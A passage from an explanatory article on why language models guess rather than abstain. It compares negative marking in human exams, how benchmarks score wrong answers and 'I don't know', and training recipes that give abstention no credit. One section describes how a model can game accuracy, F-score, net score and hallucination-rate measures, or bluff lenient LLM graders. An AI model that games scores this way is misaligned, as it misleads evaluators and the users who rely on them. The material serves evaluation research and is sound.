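The preprint supported the argument about selection with a survey of benchmarks and a few trials on popular chatbots. The *Nature* article adds the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini and the experiment on four leading models. In that experiment, an error-reducing method improved scores at every penalty tested when each question stated the scoring rule. The article also renames the proposal from "explicit confidence targets" to "open rubrics", a broader term for any question that states how errors and abstentions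 count.

### Objections and concessions

Wei Xing objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users may dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to favour guessing even if every benchmark penalized it. Kalai and colleagues offer no data on how users react. Their framework does allow milder caution than "I don't know". For example, a model unsure of a date could say "sometime in autumn" or ask for more context. Such replies might annoy users less, but an accuracy benchmark that requires the exact date gives them no credit either.

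To abstain well, a model must also identify which of its answers are doubtful, which can take extra computation. According to the summary on OpenAI's website, which appeared before Xing's article, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori, however, "has to determine its confidence", and most questions put to a large model are likewise ones it has partial knowledge about.

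Calibration alone isn't enough for this, since a calibrated model may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Telling them apart can take extra computation: in the *Nature* experiment, each model answered twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed, which took three calls instead of the usual one. Kalai and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity and note that more efficient ones exist.

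In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics don't fully reflect ordinary use, where people rarely say how confident they want a model to be. An open rubric can test whether a model follows a threshold of 75% or 90%, but someone who asks a chatbot how many people a lift can carry won't give a threshold, so the model has to judge the stakes itself. They suggest that benchmarks could test this judgement by leaving the rule unstated and setting a penalty to suit each question, but acknowledge that it is difficult to decide how much harm each wrong answer does.

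## Human exams: what penalties for wrong answers do to guessing

Examiners deducted marks for wrong answers long before anyone proposed doing the same to language models, so there are decades of evidence on how people respond. However, most of their penalties were far too small for test-takers to need 75% or 90% confidence before answering was worthwhile.

### The classical penalty

The usual method is called formula scoring. On a test with k options per question, a candidate with R right answers and W wrong ones scores

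S = R − W/(k − 1)

and blanks count for nothing. With five options, each error costs 1/4 of a point. Someone who picks blindly is right one time in five, so the guess is worth 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average, the same as a blank. If the candidate can rule out one option, a guess among the other four is worth 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4) = 1/16. Its value rises to 1/6 with two options ruled out and 3/8 with three.

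The rule therefore removes the expected gain from blind guessing but not from informed guessing, as examiners intend. Under the standard instructions, which Frary describes in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, candidates should omit a question only if they would be guessing among all the choices. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that a candidate who wants only the highest expected score never gains by omitting, since even a blind guess scores the same on average as an omission.

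The classical penalty of 1/(k − 1) gives a confidence threshold of t = 1/k, the accuracy of a blind guess. The last column below compares it with the 9-point penalty needed for a 90% threshold.

| Possible answers | Classical penalty | Threshold | A 9-point penalty is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true/false) | 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 25% | 27 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 20% | 36 |
| 365 (a birthday) | 1/364 | 0.3% | 3,276 |

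Open-ended questions have a huge number of possible answers, so the classical penalty for a wrong answer shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example of 3,650 strangers' birthdays, the classical formula gives the guessing model 10 − 3,640/364 = 0 points, the same score as a model that always abstains, and any slight clue about the dates would put the guesser ahead. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the guesser scores −32,750. Exams are a precedent for penalizing errors, but their usual formula would do little to discourage a language model from guessing.

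### A century of negative marking

Formula scoring goes back to the early 1900s, according to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 dissertation. Early trials had mixed results. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring tests, describes several trials of right-minus-wrong scoring, the version of the rule for two-option questions. In two trials, it was less reliable than counting right answers, meaning it ranked candidates less consistently. In another, it was more valid, meaning closer to what the examiner wanted to measure, in four of five longer exams.

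The formula rests on the idea that people either know an answer or pick at random. By 1952, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the American test developer Educational Testing Service (ETS), listed several reasons to doubt this, including that candidates often have partial knowledge and that some are more willing to gamble than others.

Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, another ETS report, calculated that dropping the formula usually reduced validity only a little, although a test might need noticeably more questions to make up the loss. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, offered a better justification for keeping the formula. He called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible" and assumed instead that candidates who face a penalty omit only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed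 completely at random. If so, formula scores are more reliable than counts of right answers.

The advantage comes from removing noise. A blind guess on a five-option question averages zero under the formula, but each guess earns either +1 or −1/4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over twenty such guesses, the standard deviation grows to about 2.2 points in a candidate's total, which leaving the questions blank would avoid.

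Many large exams adopted penalties for wrong answers. The American SAT deducted 1/4 of a point on five-option questions when Baldiga (2012) described it in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues listed the SAT, AP and GRE as exams that had penalized errors in earlier years, and India's JEE, NEET and GATE among the national exams that use or have used penalties.

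Medical schools in several countries adopted formula scoring for progress tests, which students take repeatedly during their training. Dutch schools then switched to a computer-adaptive test without a "don't know" option, as van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*. The schools wanted to measure ability more reliably and accurately.

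### Penalties reduce guessing unevenly

In a controlled experiment, Baldiga gave 406 people 20 history questions each from SAT practice tests. Of the 102 participants who faced no penalty for wrong answers, all but one answered every question. When participants lost 1/4 of a point for each wrong answer, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average, and skipping lowered the expected score.

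The experiment also tested whether differences in knowledge, confidence or willingness to take risks explained the gender gap in skipping. Participants later had to answer all 20 questions again and estimate their chance of being right on each, with a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Women and men were equally confident, and women still skipped more after Baldiga controlled for knowledge. Participants also chose whether to accept gambles with the same payoffs as the test but known odds. In the published version of the study, risk preferences explain less than half of the gap.

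The test's description, as well as its scoring rule, affected how many questions people skipped. In sessions where the experimenter presented the questions as SAT material, the number skipped under the penalty fell from 2.87 to 1.62, although the payoffs were the same.

Evidence from real exams mostly shows that people answer nearly every question when wrong answers carry no penalty. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study of a Portuguese medical school, reports that the usual response rate is very close to 100% when only right answers affect the score. But Rosich, Suárez and colleagues describe an online entrance exam for a training programme in which women left more questions blank than men did, even though wrong answers were not penalised.

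Rewarding blanks has a similar effect to penalizing wrong answers. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests in which a blank earned nothing on half the questions and a point on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys when a blank earned a point.

It is less clear how much these differences affect scores. After Chile removed penalties from its national university entrance exam, gaps between men's and women's scores narrowed, mainly among high performers and in maths, social science and chemistry (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020, *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*). In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna estimate that women and high-ability students taking Turkey's entrance exam are more averse to risk but lose few points because of it. They conclude that the gain in accuracy from less guessing justifies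 the penalty.

A field experiment with more than 500 Spanish undergraduates also found that penalties did not harm women. Funk and Perrone, in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions on a microeconomics exam carried penalties. Women outscored men on both parts of the exam, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion changed how many questions students answered but not their overall scores. Penalties clearly change how often people answer, but their effect on who scores well depends on the exam and the candidates.

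### Partial knowledge behind the blanks

When wrong answers are penalized, a score depends on both what candidates know and how cautious they are. To separate the two, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, gave 337 Dutch radiology residents two true/false tests of 100 questions. On one test, a wrong answer lost a point and "don't know" scored zero. On the other, only right answers counted, which gave a separate measure of knowledge.

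Residents chose "don't know" on 26% to 30% of the penalized questions. Among men with similar knowledge and training, those who chose it 10 percentage points more often had penalized scores about 4 points lower. For women the difference was about 2.5 points. Women used the option slightly more often but seemed to judge better when to use it, so their scores were no lower overall. After allowing for training and gender, differences in knowledge accounted for 27% of the variation in penalized scores, and use of "don't know" accounted for another 8%.

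Penalized scores were nonetheless more reliable, at 0.74 against 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. This agrees with Lord's prediction but doesn't prove that the penalized test measured knowledge better, because a candidate's caution affects many questions in the same direction and so can also make scores more consistent.

Researchers can also test Lord's assumption. Suppose two students each score 60 on a test of 200 four-option questions, with 1/3 of a point off for each error. One answers everything and gets 95 right and 105 wrong. The other gets 75 right and 45 wrong, and leaves 80 blank. If the blanks are questions the second student knows nothing about, blind guessing would add 20 right answers on average, for a total of 95. The two students should then do equally well on a test that requires an answer to every question.

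Van Wijk and colleagues followed 5,914 medical students through the Dutch switch from a penalized test, which allowed blanks, to an adaptive test, which required answers. Among students with equal scores on the penalized test, those who had left more blanks generally did better on the adaptive test. An increase of one standard deviation in blanks was associated with an adaptive test score 0.47 standard deviations higher among first-year students and 0.22 higher among fifth-years. Students therefore probably left many questions blank even though they knew enough to earn points by answering.

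This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. The two tests differed in format as well as scoring, and the researchers did not directly measure why students left questions blank. When they sorted fifth-year students into clusters with similar scores and habits, the relation turned negative within most clusters. Some older students may have used the "don't know" option well enough to score higher on the penalized test than they could have without it.

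### Marks for stated probabilities

A blank answer looks the same whether a candidate has no idea or is torn between two options. Confidence-weighted marking is meant to capture the difference. The statistician Bruno de Finetti discussed such methods in 1965, and Massengill and Shuford worked out the best test-taking strategies for six scoring procedures in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (1966). Under a suitable scoring rule, candidates do best by reporting how likely they actually think each option is to be correct.

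For example, an examiner could award twice the probability a candidate gave to the correct option, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. A candidate who thinks two options are equally likely and gives each 50% scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if either one is correct. Putting 100% on one of them scores +1 or −1 with equal chances, so bluffing lowers the candidate's average score from 0.5 to zero.

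University teachers have used such rules in their courses. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams on which students assign a probability to every option. In a simpler version, certainty-based marking, students state their level of confidence in each answer, and their marks are adjusted for it. Van Wijk and colleagues cite evidence that this improves the assessment of knowledge and helps distinguish ignorance from overconfidence, but risk-averse students tend to understate their certainty on answers that are probably right. Risk attitude can therefore distort stated confidence as well as the decision to answer.

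### From exam candidates to language models

Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorse counting only right answers because it discourages omissions. If everyone guesses, differences in caution have less effect on scores. This is a sensible aim for an exam that measures knowledge, where a false answer harms only the candidate, but a language model's false answers can harm its users. Ravesloot and colleagues acknowledge that doctors, similarly, need to recognize when they know too little to make an informed guess. If a test is supposed to assess that ability, it should also measure how candidates differ in their use of "don't know."

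The comparison with exams works best when the test-taker knows the scoring rule, as with open rubrics. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in this way abstained more as the stated threshold rose. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini switched almost entirely to answering, much as Baldiga's participants behaved when wrong answers carried no penalty. In a small trial, the models performed similarly whether the instructions described a penalty for errors or credit for abstaining. The wording may not affect people either. Baldiga mentions a field experiment by Krawczyk in which presenting an exam question as a chance to gain or to lose made no difference to how often students answered.

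A penalty for wrong answers can be unfair to students who are cautious by temperament. A model's tendency to answer or abstain, however, is a product of training. Che and colleagues showed this when penalties on hard questions made a small model stop answering easy ones. Developers can try to change that tendency, and a test of a deployed model should also measure it.

But most of these exam studies measure what people do after hearing a rule, which is closer to putting the rule in a model's prompt than to training the model on it. They don't show whether years of right/wrong marking make a person guess more in general. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while models are always in "test-taking" mode. They offer this as an analogy and don't test it on people.

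Students can also be good at deciding when to answer without being good judges of their own knowledge. Van Wijk and colleagues cite a study by Cecilio-Fernandes and others in which medical students' judgements of their own accuracy got worse over time. They think senior students were more likely to have learned better test strategies than to have become better judges of what they knew.

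## Benchmark surveys: how scores treat wrong answers and abstentions

The best-known benchmarks for language models rarely deduct marks for wrong answers, although entrance exams and medical progress tests often have. Kalai and colleagues examined ten of these benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" may score lower than a flawed answer.

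### Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards

Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues selected ten using popular leaderboards (public rankings of models). Eight come from two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, uses five tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard uses six, with three appearing on both. The other two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

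| Benchmark | Content | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Pass or fail on each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Grade from 1 to 10 | Partial |
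| BBH | 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, Level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | Code must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

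WildBench, the exception, uses language models as graders. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a poor response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" fits the first description better, so it could score lower than an answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording and don't report how graders treated actual abstentions.

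Language models also grade answers to Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and such graders sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct. This creates another incentive to bluff, even in mathematics.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the method of choosing them affects the count. HELM's Safety leaderboard, for example, includes the bias test in which "unknown" is often the right answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. The survey also records whether a test rewards guessing, but not by how much. MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench both favour an attempt over an abstention, but a blind guess among MMLU-Pro's ten options scores a tenth of a point on average, while a random code change almost never passes the tests in SWE-bench.

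### Counting errors and abstentions separately

SimpleQA was built to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader that marks each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". If a model names a person and adds that it isn't sure, the grader still marks the answer correct or incorrect depending on the name. A reply that neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer, such as "more than 50k" citations when the reference answer is "120k", counts as not attempted.

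SimpleQA consists of deliberately hard questions, so error rates on it don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items have faults such as an ambiguous question or a second valid answer. Google later produced a revised set. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the main changes were removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key.

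Suppose a model gets c questions right and i wrong, and abstains on n. Five measures are in common use:

- Accuracy = c / (c + i + n)
- Accuracy among attempted questions = c / (c + i)
- F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + n)
- Hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis calculates it = i / (i + n)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, an average that stays low if either one is low. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a public implementation of both tests, reports the F-score alongside the raw shares.

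The last two measures are the main figures in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index. The grader also has a fourth category, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. The net score counts these answers as neither right nor wrong, and the hallucination rate includes them in its denominator, along with abstentions.

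That denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, keeps this definition and renames the index "Net Score". The table applies all five measures to the invented models A and B from the beginning, two extreme strategies, and the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared. It assumes that no answer is partially correct.

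| Model | Right / wrong / abstained (%) | Accuracy | Accuracy among attempted | F-score | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 55 / 5 | 40% | 42% | 41% | −15 | 92% |
| B | 40 / 10 / 50 | 40% | 80% | 53% | +30 | 17% |
| Answers only its surest question | 1 / 0 / 99 | 1% | 100% | 2% | +1 | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | Undefined | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| o4-mini | 20.6 / 76.8 / 2.6 | 21% | 21% | 21% | −56 | 97% |
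| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 / 20.8 / 63.2 | 16% | 43% | 23% | −5 | 25% |

### How to game each measure

A model can raise its accuracy by guessing whenever it is unsure. Measuring accuracy only on attempted questions rewards skipping instead, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and skips the other 99 scores 100%.

The F-score seems to solve both problems because it penalizes skipping and guessing, but it still rewards many poor guesses. Wei and colleagues, crediting Kalai, show that a model always gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure. The formula in fact sets a lower bar than that. Let D stand for the denominator, 2c + 2i + n. If a model answers a question it would have skipped, D grows by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. With probability q of being right, the answer raises the F-score on average when

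(2c + 2q) / (D + 1) > 2c / D, which simplifies to q > c/D

and c/D is half the current F-score. Model B has an F-score of 53%, so it gains from any guess with more than about a 27% chance of being right. Suppose it answers all 50 questions it had skipped and gets 15 of them right. Its F-score rises to 55%, even though its wrong answers increase from 10 to 45. The bar is lowest for the weakest models, which have the most to guess about.

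The net score is the ordinary error penalty with L = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. This closes the loophole, but it also rewards answering with a 55% chance of being right, whatever the question is about. Wei and colleagues suggest setting a larger penalty to suit the intended use. With a penalty of 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the eight models they tested reached 90%.

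A model can also get a relatively high net score by abstaining on every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would give a score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. None of the models came close to doing this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. A more practical strategy is to round the answer when the last digit is uncertain, since a less precise figure might count as partially correct and avoid the penalty for an error.

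The net score combines knowledge with caution, so a model can also do well on it while guessing a lot. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model led the index in late 2025 with 13 points. It led mostly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of the previous accuracy leader. Its hallucination rate remained high.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these measures to game. A model that always abstains has a rate of zero, and so does one that answers only what it is sure of. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows little can get a low rate by declining most questions, but it would not be very useful for answering them.

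More knowledge can even make this rate worse. If model B learned the answers to 25 of the questions it used to skip, it would have 65 right, 10 wrong and 25 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to 29%, although it would give no more false answers. The rate therefore needs to appear beside accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%, so it got about 37% of all questions wrong. Zieminski explains in a newsletter about the model that the 86% isn't the share of its answers that were wrong.

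A benchmark's instructions to the model matter as well as its scoring formula. SimpleQA's prompt contains only the question, while AA-Omniscience's includes instructions to answer only if confident and a statement that abstaining is better than being wrong. A high error rate on AA-Omniscience is stronger evidence of a problem because the model has been instructed not to guess. But the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't work out how confident it needs to be before answering.

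### What leading leaderboards count in 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the main rankings of new models, has changed since the ten-benchmark survey. In November 2025 it combined ten tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but not AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis added in version 4.0. In version 5.0, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate" for another 5% (Raschka, 2026).

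These weights affect when a model should answer those questions. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, model B gains about 0.086 index points when it answers one more of the 100 questions correctly and loses about 0.083 when it answers wrongly. It should therefore answer only when it is at least 49% sure, almost the same threshold as under the net score. For model A, which rarely abstains, the threshold is about 79%, because each additional correct answer also shrinks the denominator of its already high hallucination rate.

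However, the change covers only 15% of the index. Most of the rest comes from agentic work, coding and science tasks. For example, FrontierCode grades whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, and Terminal-Bench-Science runs tests on each finished task. A model that admits it can't do such a task presumably scores no better than one that tries and fails. A developer who wants a higher total still has much more to gain from having the model attempt all of these tasks than from having it abstain well on factual questions.

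Outside the index, Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This rule doesn't reward a model for submitting nothing, but it penalizes an invented citation more than most benchmarks would, so a model can score better by leaving out a doubtful one.

Some developers have adopted abstention-aware scores in their own reports. Kalai and colleagues take the term "net score" from Anthropic's system card (a safety and performance report) for Claude Opus 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the net score was the key measure of factual hallucination there too. On an internal set of hard questions, Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong the remaining 27%, for a net score of about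 33.

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to separate errors from abstentions, but Kalai and colleagues observe that accuracy often serves as its headline figure, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Reducing SimpleQA's three-way result to a single number can bring back the binary scoring that the survey found on the ten benchmarks.

### A ranking that depends on the instructions

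o4-mini answered about 200 more of the 4,326 plain questions correctly than GPT-5-mini did. GPT-5-mini did better on every other measure in the table above, and its net score was more than 50 points higher.

When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, the accuracy ranking also reversed. GPT-5-mini answered about 70 more questions correctly, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With this instruction, differences in accuracy reflect differences in knowledge, because there are too few abstentions to distort the comparison.

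Unlike its accuracy, GPT-5-mini's F-score fell slightly when the model guessed, from 23.4% to 22.0%. The F-score is lenient toward wrong answers, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right, below the 11.7% needed to keep the score from falling.

The exact figures differ between the two reports. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported on OpenAI's website that GPT-5-mini (under the name gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. In the *Nature* run, it got 16% right and abstained on 63%. o4-mini's accuracy was also slightly higher in the earlier report, when it got 24% right and 75% wrong. Different settings might explain the changes, but neither source discusses them. A gap in accuracy of a few points is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. The gap in errors is much more reliable, since o4-mini gave about three times as many wrong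 answers as GPT-5-mini in the earlier report and almost four times as many in the *Nature* run.

Both are reasoning models, so reasoning models can differ greatly in how often they guess. In older SimpleQA results, GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't write a long reasoning chain, abstained on 0.9% of questions, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, abstained on 28.5%. Their accuracy was almost the same (8.6% and 8.1%), but GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of questions wrong and o1-mini 63.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that o1-mini may have used its reasoning to recognize what it didn't know. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, but it is evidence against the claim that reasoning training always makes a model guess more.

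### Stating the scoring rule in the question

If benchmarks shape what developers build, the scoring rule should affect whether a method for reducing hallucinations looks worth adopting. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The method was the consistency check mentioned earlier. The system returned a model's first answer if the model judged that its two answers agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. The idea is that a model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing.

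In the table below, each arrow points from the model's result without the check to its result with it. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores, so rounding could shift them by a point.

| Model | Plain question: right | Plain question: wrong | Score with no penalty, rule stated | Score with penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
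| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On plain questions, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat. GPT-5, for example, gave about 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 fewer right ones.

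With open rubrics, the check instead raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gain has a different cause at zero than at higher penalties, where much of it comes from the penalty itself and would appear even if the penalty were hidden from the models. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the answers to plain questions, without having told the models, the check again raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

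Abstaining is pointless when wrong answers carry no penalty, so for that rule the researchers replaced the consistency prompt with one that asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. The check could help only because of this change. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 show that a second attempt and a comparison can improve accuracy a little, but they don't show that a model can be cautious without losing points when only right answers count.

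Stating the scoring rule also raised the models' scores without the check. Under a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it didn't know the rule and 0.22 when it did, a gain about as large as the check gave it on plain questions. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. At least some models can withhold answers when the question gives them a reason to, so part of their guessing on ordinary benchmarks is due to the format rather than an inability to detect doubt.

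The instruction to guess also changed how the models compared on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5 gained about one point and Grok 4 none. This narrowed Claude's gap behind GPT-5 from 12 points to 4. Like GPT-5-mini, Claude often abstained on plain questions, so its ordinary accuracy understated what it knew.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give another reason for putting the scoring rule in the question. If a benchmark penalizes errors without saying how much, no model that makes mistakes can be best under both a lenient penalty and a strict one. If the question states the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can adjust and might be the best at every threshold. The thresholds could even be arbitrary, since the test is whether the model responds to them correctly. They call this ability "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can measure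 it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence percentage.

The paper describes its experiment as stylized and warns against using it to rank the four models, because each ran on default settings, without tuning or equalized costs. The scoring also classes every response as right, wrong or abstained, so it ignores how serious an error is and gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

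There is also some doubt about which OpenAI model was tested. The *Nature* article names GPT-5, while the guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give a total cost of $2,778.56. The discrepancy affects the label on one row of the table more than it affects the argument, since the check had the same kind of effect on all four models.

A larger limitation is that the experiment changed prompts and scores but not training, so it can't show whether a model trained under open rubrics would guess less when a user asks a plain question.

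## Training documents: how published recipes leave abstention unrewarded

A training reward changes a model directly, whereas a benchmark affects it only if developers respond to its scores. Several developers have published their reward rules and the filters they apply to training problems, and these documents show how training treats the answer "I don't know."

Most published recipes leave abstention unrewarded by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. They also omit the problems on which abstaining would be right, so the model never has a chance to earn credit for it. Published recipes rarely penalize abstention by scoring it below a wrong answer.

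The evidence comes from seven recipes. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1, Tulu 3 and DAPO, have already been described. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a small maths model, and published its reward rule in *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (2025). Sarch, Cai and colleagues train models to reason about images in *Vero* (2026). *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies DAPO so that models learn more from difficult problems.

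| Recipe | Reward in the reasoning stage | Problems that are unsolvable or hard to check | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 if correct, 0 otherwise, plus a format reward | Leaves out proofs | Same as a wrong answer |
| *Tulu 3* | 10 if correct, 0 otherwise; −10 if the response never ends | Uses only prompts that a program can check | Same as a wrong answer |
| *DAPO* | +1 if correct, −1 otherwise; up to 1 point off for length | Turns answers into integers; skips problems that every sample fails | Same as a wrong answer |
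| *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong or badly formatted | Removes problems its checker can't grade | Same as a wrong answer |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Rule-based check | Removes queries that are hard to verify; keeps only learnable ones | No credit described |
| Sarch and colleagues | Depends on the type of task | Remove ambiguous and unverifiable questions | Correct only if it matches the reference answer |
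| *Learning from Hard Prompts* | Extra weight for correct responses on hard problems | Uses DAPO's problems and sampling | Same as in DAPO |

### Choosing the problems

An automatic check needs an answer to compare with. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Luo and colleagues removed problems that sympy, an algebra program, can't evaluate, because judging them with a language model instead might slow training and make the reward noisier. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions so that all 17,000 answers are integers. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

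The reasons for these choices are practical and unrelated to abstention, but as a side effect, almost every remaining problem has a definite answer. Even when a model can't find that answer, "I don't know" is almost never the correct response.

Sarch and colleagues inspected about 50 examples from each candidate dataset and required each question to have a single verifiable answer. A language model then removed questions that were ambiguous, didn't match the image or had no objectively correct answer in the visible content. A user might well ask the price of a jacket whose label is out of view, and the right reply is that the photo doesn't show the price. The filter would remove this question, so the model would have no chance to give that reply in training.

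In a test on one model, the filter raised average accuracy on spatial tasks by 1.9 points and lowered it on science and maths by 1.8. Sarch and colleagues kept the filter because they judged that it generally helped with noisy datasets.

Qwen's developers also filtered by difficulty. They dropped questions that an earlier model could answer without a reasoning chain, partly to stop the new model from relying on superficial guessing. For reinforcement learning they kept 3,995 problems, all "learnable" for the model at that point. This requirement excludes problems far beyond the model's ability, on which it should abstain.

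Some recipes include problems that make guessing easy. About a quarter of DeepSeek's reasoning prompts were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. If a model hasn't learned the subject and its 16 samples pick options at random, at least one will be correct 99% of the time with four options and 88% with eight. If any sample is correct, an abstention would score below the group's average, so training would discourage it. On an open question that the model never gets right, the right/wrong reward produces no update. Multiple-choice questions therefore reward guessing even on subjects the model hasn't learned. Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of two-option questions to reduce guessing, but kept questions with more options.

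One of their sample questions asks whether anything blocks a robot from reaching a drawer. The options include "Cannot be determined", and the reference answer is "No". Such options could teach a model to recognize missing information, but only if they are sometimes the correct answer.

### Choosing the examples to imitate

Fine-tuning examples pass through similar filters. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. If the reference answer is a number, this filter discards "I can't solve this" along with the wrong answers. The model therefore gets almost no examples of abstaining on a reasoning problem, although it isn't penalized for abstaining at this stage.

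This gap can pass from one model to another. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on the same collection, which also includes about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. Luo and colleagues trained DeepScaleR from one of those smaller models, using a reward that gives no credit for abstaining.

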